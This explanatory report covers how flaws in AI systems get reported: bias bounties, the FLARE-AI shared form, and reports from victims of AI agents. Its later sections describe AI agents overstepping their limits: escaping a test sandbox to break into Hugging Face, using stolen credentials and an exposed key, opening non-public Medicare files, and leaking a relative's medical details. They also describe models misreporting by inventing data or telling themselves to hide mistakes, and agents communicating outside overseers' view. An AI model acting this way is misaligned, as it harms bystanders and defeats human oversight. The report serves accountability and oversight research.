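The judges were researchers from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety, UL Research Institutes. They had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and whether an answer was harmful when a user might want it for innocent reasons. They could also consult legal experts. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges could assess all 200 reports partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. A public channel would receive more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training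 the model to refuse it. This would make triage easier but could deprive people of a useful service because the company lacks a suitable expert.

While reviewing reports, the judges found a mistake in their own system. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system should have guaranteed a refusal. Instead, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. As with the faults in Claude, people had complained about a model's behaviour when part of the cause was in the surrounding software. Participants couldn't see that software, so they couldn't have identified the fault in a bug report.

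Most of the organisers' other lessons concern the work of handling reports. They recommend:

- a template and published examples of successful reports, so that judges don't have to explain the standard to each person;
- a way for participants to label each answer, for example as safe or unsafe, which the organisers consider the most powerful single improvement;
- a record of each participant's past reports, because some arguments did not match the data submitted with them.

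The last recommendation would save time, but it could also push newcomers to the back of the queue, and someone reporting a serious harm will often be a newcomer.

### When changing the documentation is the remedy

One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that a claim that OLMo supported all common uses could cover legal advice. The researcher easily got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. In response, the organisers amended the model card to exclude legal advice. Other OLMo documentation, which participants had not seen, already excluded it.

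McGregor and colleagues had in mind two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had made up. They argue that the model card's new wording substantially reduces the likelihood of similar harm by responsible users. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to have read the model card, and the change did not stop OLMo from answering legal questions. The amendment is more useful to companies that build products on OLMo, since their engineers have more reason to read the card.

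The standard also gives a company an incentive to promise less. The Allen Institute made its claims too broad on purpose, but a company that has to pay for every contradiction would prefer to make a few cautious ones. The document can permit everything except uses the company has found to be unsafe, or permit only the uses it lists. McGregor and colleagues favour some combination of the two. A list of permitted uses would encourage the company to test each one first, but people would still use a general chatbot for other things.

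### Coordinated flaw disclosure in practice

The contest was a trial of coordinated flaw disclosure, a proposal by Cattell and colleagues to adapt computer security's reporting process to AI. Cattell also co-authored the OLMo paper. The contest tested some of the proposal's four main parts much more thoroughly than others.

The first is an extended model card that covers the whole system, with a mission statement and precise measures of performance. The contest tested this part in practice, and the mistake with WildGuard supports describing the whole system, because a card that described OLMo and WildGuard separately could have been accurate about both and still wrong about what users would experience.

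The documented scope should also grow as people find new uses for a model. Cattell and colleagues propose setting a threshold, such as a percentage of users, and reviewing uses every three or six months. Once a use passes the threshold, people can report flaws in how the model handles it, even if the company never planned for that use. If enough people asked OLMo for legal advice, this rule might bring it back into scope despite the amended card. The contest was too short to test the rule. A threshold based on popularity would also repeat the problem with Twitter's rubric, because a rare use can cause severe harm.

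An independent panel would hear appeals when a company rejected a report. The company could show the panel confidential data that it did not want to give the reporter, and the panel could check whether the reporter's examples were unrepresentative. In the OLMo contest, the model's own developer and its safety partner judged the reports. Volunteers helped participants argue their case but could not overrule the judges. The contest therefore provides little evidence of whether a company would accept an outside decision that its model was flawed.

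The last part is automatic verification, in which a reporter submits prompts and unacceptable answers, and software checks that the problem exists. The OLMo contest had a partial version, since its records proved what the model had answered. If a model answers differently each time, the software would have to run the prompts repeatedly and compare the failure rate with the documented one. This would work well for many jailbreaks but would be much harder for Daniel's month of conversations, because each prompt depended on what he and the chatbot had said before.

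Parts of this approach had influence by 2026, but the large companies' paid programmes did not adopt its central rule. OpenAI, for example, assesses reports to its safety bounty for plausible and material harm, not for whether they contradict a model card. Longpre, another co-author of the OLMo paper, later developed FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form.

### What payment buys and what it costs

Payment can persuade skilled people to do tedious work. The OLMo engineer could have stopped after his first jailbreak, but he stayed to learn how to demonstrate a systematic flaw. Chowdhury also thought payment was fair, because people had been finding biases in companies' products for years without reward. A contest can also give researchers access to the system and clear permission to test it, which they may value more than $500.

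The prospect of a reward also affects what people look for. Most OLMo reports were about ways around the safeguards, although the model card made many other claims that participants could have tested. Hackers enjoy this work and are good at it, and a harmful answer is easy to recognise. Twitter's contest drew reports of a wider range of harms, probably because its rubric gave points for explaining who would suffer and why. Even there, a participant could demonstrate a bias with a set of images, without knowing anything about the lives of the people affected. Kulynych noted that many algorithmic harms come from a product's design. For example, a company may not regard the spread of clickbait as a bug if clickbait keeps people on its site.

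The people harmed may also be poorly represented among the entrants. Twitter received entries from around the world and from people with no expertise in machine learning, including entries about veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. But entrants still needed the time and confidence to write up an analysis within a week. In *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), Kenway, François and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League warn against communities that value technical skill above other knowledge. Drawing on interviews with people who run bounties and a case study of Twitter's contest, they recommend recruiting community advocates and paying them fairly.

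Even when affected people take part, the company usually decides how much their findings count. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of harms to queer people, criticises bias bounties because the public rarely has a say in how companies evaluate reports. Twitter asked the contest's four judges to comment on its rubric, but all four were technology specialists, and one was Twitter's own head of security. An affected community could help write the rubric before a contest opens. In Twitter's case, this would also have let Costanza-Chock raise the objection about small groups in time.

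Kenway and colleagues found that bounty platforms usually let the company keep reports secret. They also argue that companies need "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them. Twitter and the Allen Institute were unusually open about what participants found, but Twitter lost most of its capacity to act on such findings when it dismissed its META team. The prize fund costs less than the work of judging reports and fixing the problems they describe. At two hours each, 200 reports would take one judge 400 hours, or ten working weeks, not counting any repairs.

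A bounty would have been little use to Maria, because she could not have shown from her brother's case alone that ChatGPT systematically encouraged delusions. A company could still use her report to choose the subject of a contest, and pay researchers to measure how often its chatbot encourages delusions. Unpaid complaints led Twitter to change its product before it had offered anyone a prize.

The Algorithmic Justice League renamed its Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project the CRASH Project and gave it a purpose closer to Maria's needs. The League describes a tenant locked out of her home by facial recognition software that works poorly on Black faces, and asks how to route her report to a journalist, a lawyer, a community organiser or a technologist. She needs to get back into her home whether or not she can prove that the software fails systematically.

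## FLARE-AI and the attempt to build one form for every report

Like the tenant locked out by facial recognition software, AI researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, especially when it affects several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a common system for reporting such flaws. Some of these researchers then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website where anyone can fill in one form about any general-purpose AI system and choose which organisations should receive it. They released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

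### The 2025 proposal

The proposal's 34 authors came from universities, AI companies, bug bounty platforms and non-profits. They were particularly concerned about flaws that transfer from one model to others with similar designs or training data. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, or only one developer. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that reports either disappear into a developer's inbox or appear on social media, and that neither ensures the flaw is fixed.

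The proposal has four parts:

- Researchers would submit a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. For bad outputs, it would also include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and mitigated the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this.
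- Developers would offer a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans to researchers who follow published rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would forward each report to everyone who could help, such as data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies, and eventually publish it. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait and consider requests for more time.

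The centre is the most ambitious part. CERT/CC already does similar work for software, but an AI coordinator would also have to find out which products contain an affected model, and companies often don't disclose this.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and some of the forwarding. It can't provide a safe harbour, because only a developer can promise not to sue people who test its models.

### Twelve existing systems

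Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and organisations that collect reports of AI failures. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had processes for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 in OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd to 53 in MITRE ATLAS, which mainly records attacks on AI systems.

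This table compares some of those forms with FLARE-AI. The last column shows how many kinds of information each form covers, such as when the problem happened or who was affected.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI security (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic security (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
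| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover fewer than FLARE-AI's 30, and OpenAI's content form covers fewer than its much shorter security form. The content form is also the only one of the 12 systems with neither a process for sharing reports nor a way to make them public. Maria, whose brother believes ChatGPT helped him discover a suppressed law of physics, would probably have to use that form.

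Longpre and colleagues identify five design problems from the survey and conversations with people who send and receive reports. Many AI researchers did not know about existing channels, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those who found a channel had to work out whether it covered the flaw they wanted to report. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Organisations also classify harms differently, so a report written for one may not fit another's categories.

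The forms often didn't ask for details that would help engineers. Most asked only for a model's name, or left other details to an open text box. But people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product, and a fault may occur in only one of these. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about public disclosure, which affects how urgently a company needs to act.

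The fourth problem is that companies rarely share reports with each other. Eight systems were counted as coordinating with others because they have a process for doing so, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that a finder who wants to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in their forms.

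The last problem concerns evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting process, although Google has a separate route for illegal content.

### Short forms and useful reports

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Security researchers also used early versions of the form to report real flaws.

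People who report flaws wanted a short form because they feared that too many required questions would discourage others, but people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers asked for a way to identify the conversation and for the reporter's country, since some legal duties depend on the country.

Both groups have a point. Suppose 1,000 people start a short form, 60 per cent finish it, and 20 per cent of the finished reports have enough detail for staff to act on. That gives 120 usable reports. If only 25 per cent finish a longer form but 60 per cent of their reports are usable, the company gets 150. But if the people who give up are mostly worried relatives, the company could get more reports about jailbreaks and lose nearly all its reports about delusions.

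FLARE-AI requires only six fields and makes the rest optional to try to satisfy both groups. It also hides questions that earlier answers make irrelevant, so someone reporting an accidental harm does not have to describe an attacker's methods. This seems better than making everyone answer 30 questions, though a recipient may still get only the six required answers and have to write back for more.

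Several changes made the form easier for people without technical training. Reporters can choose "unknown" for the model, and definitions appear when they hover over technical terms. The "policy violations" section became "potential policy violations" because the original title seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

Academics also pointed out that flattery may look minor in one conversation but do serious harm across a population. The form therefore asks separately about severity for individuals and for society. This would help Daniel, the café saver, whose single transcript might otherwise look trivial. But he may not know how many other people the chatbot flatters, so he would be guessing about the severity for society.

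The published list of experts does not include ordinary users or relatives of people who have been harmed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their consultation focused on North America and Europe, but the absence of these groups may matter just as much. A security researcher can tell them that a form is too long for a busy expert, but is less likely to know what would confuse Maria.

### Filing Maria's report

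Suppose Maria finds FLARE-AI and decides to report what happened to her brother. The form takes her through eight steps, beginning with three yes/no questions that determine what she sees next. Her main answers might look like this:

| Question or field | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Has the flaw already caused harm? | Yes |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
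| System | ChatGPT, version unknown |
| Time | The past six weeks |
| Type of harm | Psychological |
| Person affected | My brother |
| Severity for the individual | High |
| Description | ChatGPT keeps telling him he has discovered a law of physics that governments want to suppress. He has stopped going to work. |
| Steps to reproduce | Left blank |

The first two answers show whether harm has happened or might happen, and whether the problem is accidental or one an attacker could exploit. FLARE-AI has four types of report, for real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. Maria's report would be for a real-world incident. If her brother had come to no harm, she could still submit a report, presumably for a hazard.

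She can also submit the report without saying how to reproduce the problem, an omission that could easily get a report to a security bounty rejected. She can attach screenshots and explain what each one shows. She can leave out her contact details, but then nobody could ask her a question or tell her what happened to the report.

The section on potential policy violations is harder for Maria to fill in. The site displays the terms of service and acceptable use policies of the product she has chosen, but these mostly set rules for users. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw includes breaches of implicit policies, so she could write that a chatbot should not encourage delusions. OpenAI's Model Spec now contains a similar rule, but she would have to know the document exists to cite it.

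At the end, Maria can download the report as a JSON file, a text file that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, also links entries to related information, so a database can identify "ChatGPT" as an OpenAI product and group Maria's report with others about psychological harm from it. Recipients can convert the file to their own formats without retyping the report.

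The site then suggests where to send the report. It might preselect OpenAI, because Maria named ChatGPT, and an incident database, because the harm has already happened. She can change the selection or keep the file without sending it. FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default.

A completed form can still confuse its recipients. In a sample report published by Longpre and colleagues, a researcher describes extracting part of the weights of OpenAI's models. The affected-system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description mentions only two older models, ada and babbage. Software that sorted reports by that field would miss the older models. The sample also classifies the extraction as a real-world incident that has caused harm, although a security specialist might regard it as a demonstration of a vulnerability.

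### Reports that the form does not accept

If Maria had answered yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the site would have stopped her from continuing and directed her to the appropriate authorities.

In most reports, the best evidence is the output itself. But possessing or sending sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, may be a crime even for someone who only wants to report them. If the site accepted such reports, a reporter could commit an offence by attaching an image, and the site might then send it to a dozen organisations.

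Child safety experts recommended sending the prompts and images to bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They also suggested sending FLARE-AI a separate report that would name the model and describe the risk without including any of the material. Some wanted to remove the free-text boxes from that report because even a description could be illegal.

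The version that Longpre and colleagues describe blocks these reports completely. This is safer for the reporter, but a developer then has to learn from the authorities or through another channel that its model produces such images. A report limited to fixed choices might avoid that delay, if lawyers in the relevant countries judged it safe.

### The July 2026 demonstration

When FLARE-AI launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. For the others, the site produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. If OpenAI was not among those few, Maria would have had to send the file herself, perhaps to the same support desk that failed Allan Brooks. Her report would have been better organised, but she would have had no assurance that the right person would read it.

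Among other systems, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs between companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This could be very useful for a prompt injection that works on several companies' agents. Maria's report fits less well because CERT/CC's established procedures deal with security weaknesses.

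Longpre and colleagues have some evidence that the form became easier to use. The security researchers who tried early versions found unclear terms and missing options, which the team then corrected. But the team has not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs, and leaves these questions to future research. The number of repairs would be the most informative measure, since an easier form could attract more reports without getting anything fixed.

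The developers do not appear to have announced since July that the routing is complete or published figures on its use. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still maintained that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. FLARE-AI had clearly not solved the problem by then, though one month was too soon to judge it.

### Public accounts in the AI Incident Database

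The AI Incident Database instead collects news coverage of harms that have already happened and groups articles about the same event into one entry. Its entry on sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, for example, lists articles from several news outlets. Researchers and companies can search this public record without anyone's permission, unlike a private report to a developer. However, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. He also thinks the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Maria's brother might never appear in it unless a journalist wrote about him, and by then the harm would be old. The database is therefore more useful for learning from known failures than for hearing about new ones.

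### Objections to a shared form

A collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters choose who receives them. But every recipient gets a copy. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report before developers fix the flaw, and the leaks are independent, sending it to 12 recipients instead of one raises the risk to about 11 per cent. The added risk may be worth taking for a jailbreak that works on 12 companies' models, because 11 of those companies would otherwise remain unaware of it. Maria has much less reason to send details of her brother's illness to a dozen organisations.

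Longpre and colleagues also describe protections such as scanning text for personal information and sending incident databases less technical detail than developers receive. These would help, but if the story is unusual, friends might still recognise her brother after software has removed the names.

A drawback of not storing reports is that no single organisation necessarily has all of them, so it is hard to test statistically whether one group or model version accounts for too many. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages. For now the comparison seems generous, because Downdetector is useful for showing people the combined reports. The coordination centre proposed in 2025 was also meant to be a public record of known flaws and of developers' efforts to fix them. FLARE-AI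 would need its recipients to pool their reports to achieve something similar.

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias contest, warned Knight that a reporting scheme could receive a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Software companies already have this problem. Apple limited how many reports researchers could submit after it received many AI-generated reports of nonexistent vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The limit stopped the Italian company Bynario from reporting a real flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted Bynario.

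A shared form could make this worse, because a person can send one weak report to many organisations as easily as to one. If 12 organisations each received the same 1,000 weak reports and spent ten minutes on each, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, or about a year of one person's work. The structured answers should help staff sort reports faster, but a language model can fill them in too. Security researchers suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, which would reduce duplicates. Having one trusted coordinator check each report before the others receive it would probably help more, though the coordinator would need enough staff to avoid delaying reports.

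People also disagree about what belongs in each category. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from "behavioral flaws" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It counts an issue as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a feasible technical fix exists. FLARE-AI's question about bad intent does not require a known fix, so the same jailbreak could fall into different categories under the two systems.

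FLARE-AI takes its categories of flaw from lists by OWASP, a software security organisation, and its categories of harm from AIAAIC, which catalogues AI controversies. Maria can easily describe the harm as psychological, but she may find no good category for a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. Longpre and colleagues accept that any set of categories reflects a particular view of risk. Because the code is open source, other organisations can replace the categories. But if many do, someone will have to translate between the versions, which is the problem the shared form was meant to reduce. It seems wiser to keep a small common set and always let people explain the problem in their own words.

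The most serious difficulty may be getting developers to connect to FLARE-AI and act on the reports they receive. Several organisations have committed to connecting, but a developer can still ignore a well-organised report. Smaller developers may also lack the staff to connect their systems. Longpre and colleagues present voluntary participation partly as a safeguard, because it leaves reporters in control. This addresses the risk that reports will be misused much better than the risk that companies will ignore them.

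Chowdhury told Knight that reporting schemes also need the backing of credible organisations. A bill that Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced in June 2026 might provide some of that backing. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a reporting programme and support common definitions and a national database. Members of the FLARE-AI group, who advised on the bill, argue that a public database would give developers a reason to fix problems because users could compare the safety of different systems. That could be a stronger incentive than a private email, but the programme would be voluntary too.

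Other organisations are also building shared systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, presented SAFE, a platform for exchanging information about AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). If SAFE and FLARE-AI can exchange reports, people could use whichever they found first instead of having to fill in a form for each.

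## Reports about AI agents from victims, the public and other AI systems

A form such as FLARE-AI works best for someone who can name the AI system at fault. Maria could do that because she knew her brother had been talking to ChatGPT. People harmed by an AI agent often can't, because an agent acts on other people's websites and computers, and the owners may see only that somebody has been there. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal, though neither organisation had asked an agent to do anything.

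### Harm to people outside the conversation

A user who complains about a chatbot usually has a conversation to quote, an account the company can look up, and some idea of which company to blame. A bystander harmed by an AI agent may have none of these, and may never learn about the harm.

TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulated test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Six AI assistants each tried to get a refund for a train ticket after the claims deadline. The passenger told them to try everything and not to expect any help from her. One assistant, Fable 5.1, found a confidential email about the illness of the passenger's mother and shared the information with five organisations, including the train company and the bank. In real life, the passenger could check what the assistant had sent, but her mother couldn't and probably wouldn't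 know there was anything to complain about.

Another assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the local MP's office. A caseworker there could complain to the passenger, but might not think to complain to the model's developer. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the test shows such things can happen but not how often.

Sometimes outsiders do work out who is responsible. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September 2026. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the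 episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend.

The researchers got a very quick response, but they had the skill to reconstruct the pages and the public standing to embarrass a large company. A volunteer who looks after an old wiki would more likely have deleted the posts as spam.

### How two companies found the same attack

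In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models as agents to test how well they could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds the contacts between the companies, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

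| Date in 2026 | Detection and notice |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI takes it offline. |
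| 6 July | OpenAI reports a weakness in that software to its maker, JFrog. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI asks whether the attack has affected OpenAI. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and discovers that its own agents carried out the attack. |
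| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. It might have been a jailbroken commercial model or one that anyone could download. Hugging Face told law enforcement and gave an email address for people with security concerns, but it could not tell the model's developer without knowing who that was.

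OpenAI had the missing evidence but had not connected it to the attack. When its staff investigated the suspicious activity on 19 July, they found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. The next day, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI identified itself as the source only because both companies had a record of the same credentials and happened to discuss them.

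In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is fair as a description of OpenAI's own network. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face, the victim, had already detected and stopped the activity on its side. OpenAI made the connection by talking to Hugging Face.

By the end of June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were passing messages to one another through internal software. Yet even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It had also failed to act promptly on the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

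OpenAI handled the weakness in JFrog's software much better. It reported the weakness to JFrog the day after responders found the damage, because software has an owner and security staff know how to report a weakness to that owner. The agents' habit of leaving one another messages was also worth reporting, but OpenAI had no equally clear way to report odd model behaviour. Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days after OpenAI fixed the weakness and restarted the evaluations.

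OpenAI's review then found other victims. In an update on 28 July, the company wrote that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It promised to notify the services' owners directly, so the account holders may have to rely on those services to warn them.

Hugging Face also complained about AI systems that were not involved in the attack. When it asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, instead and told the companies concerned what had happened. The filters were probably working as designed, so this would have made a poor bug report, but it was useful feedback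 from a customer in an emergency.

### The files on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. On 6 October, OpenAI called its own response "not good enough".

For the first part of those twelve weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have shortened that period. After finding out, the company took at least ten more days, and possibly as many as forty, to tell the government. It may have needed some time to confirm what had happened, since a mistaken warning would have wasted the government's time, but it didn't need to finish its investigation first. With a date, the name of the portal and someone to call, officials could have started checking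 their own records.

On the day OpenAI worked out its role in the attack, it told Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. An organisation that doesn't know it has a problem can't press for an explanation, so it depends much more on the developer to report the problem.

The government could have spotted the visit on its own, but it might not have traced it to OpenAI. A website's records show which files a visitor requested and from what network address, but not necessarily whether the visitor was an AI agent or which company had trained the model. Patients who used the portal would have been even less likely to notice the visit, because they could not see those records.

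### Where the victims could have turned

If Hugging Face had guessed on 16 July that the agents belonged to OpenAI, it could have emailed OpenAI's security team, which would probably have taken such a well-known company seriously. OpenAI's published rules would not have helped much, because both its bounties are for researchers who test its products, and an unreleased research model had done most of the damage.

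The administrator of a small wiki who had found an OpenAI agent on his site would have had a harder time reporting it. Anyone can call OpenAI's phone line without an account, but an AI agent answers, and it cannot submit a report, transfer the call to a person or escalate the issue. At best it can direct callers to another reporting option, which they must then complete themselves.

The web form for reporting content is not much better suited to the administrator. OpenAI designed it for material on its own services and directs people there to report forum posts or pages made with ChatGPT Sites. A forum report should include a link to the content, but his link would lead to his own wiki. He could explain this in the form, and a careful reader might pass the report to the right team.

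Neither route helps a victim who doesn't know which developer to contact. Hugging Face would have had to write to every company with a sufficiently capable model and ask whether the agents were theirs. Even that might have failed, because the attacker could have been running a downloaded model that no company was monitoring. FLARE-AI lets reporters enter "unknown" as the name of a model, but it can't identify the developer for them.

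Victims often have good evidence of what an agent did, such as Hugging Face's event log and DSEwiki's edit history. But only the developer is likely to have the agent's instructions and a record of how it chose its actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep records such as activity logs and provide them to investigators on request. It also notes that investigators need reports to find root causes and share lessons, and that some of the processes for collecting reports remain underdeveloped.

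SAFE, the AI incident exchange mentioned in the previous section, could help with those records. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, back the proposal. Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong. This would be a real improvement if the agents' developers joined, but companies that stayed out would have no such duty. A wiki administrator would also still need someone to put his question to the members.

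### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment

On 16 September 2026, twelve days after the report on the wiki, OpenAI published its promised framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the framework covers cases in which models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight.

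OpenAI decides which cases to publish. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than they should have been. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

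It published six reports at once, all on behaviour it had found during training or evaluation:

- **Instructions to ignore constraints.** When a model's working memory fills up, it can write a summary and continue from that. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to its summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- **Instructions to hide mistakes.** During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries with instructions to conceal errors from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data.
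- **Use of somebody else's key.** A model that needed earnings figures for a California county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.
- **Uploading a file to cite it.** A user asked for a list of large lakes. The model found the answer with a program, but its instructions called for a citation from the web. It put a file online without asking the user and planned to cite that.
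- **Messages through a software store.** Models in separate training runs used an internal store of software to ask one another for missing files.
- **Sharing files through public websites.** Agents working on the same training task used public file-hosting sites to exchange files without permission.

Most of these "vulnerabilities", as Gibson calls them, are flaws in the terms used here, because the problem was in how the models behaved. Describing them is also much more informative than making a general statement about safety, because another developer could read about the summaries and check whether its own models write anything similar.

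The report on the software store covers events from the same period in May as the early signals before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published it four months later, after agents had used a similar method of communication during a serious attack. Other developers could have used the information sooner. A framework that favours new mechanisms might well have selected the case in May if staff had recognised it as important, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not.

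The priorities make sense for research but are less suited to warning victims. Suppose an agent opens confidential files at a small clinic, using a method that OpenAI has already described. Researchers would learn little from another report, so the case would rank low for publication, but the clinic would still need to know about it that day. Similarly, a public account helps the owner of the access key in the California case only if he reads it and realises that the key is his.

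Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process "remains internal and voluntary", though he considered it a step in the right direction. OpenAI investigates its own models and chooses what to release, and the framework provides no independent body for outsiders to appeal to if they think the company has missed something. The wiki episode suggests why that matters, since OpenAI acknowledged it publicly only after other people had published it.

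### Hotlines for AI systems

In September 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, opened the AI Contact Hotline, which lets AI systems write to him. Redwood studies the risks of AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt's profile on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as ryan_greenblatt, lists the address for AI systems and asks humans not to use it.

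Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two new hotlines through which agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. When agents work together, another agent may be the only witness. OpenAI's agents read one another's messages for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but most of the company's staff presumably never saw the messages.

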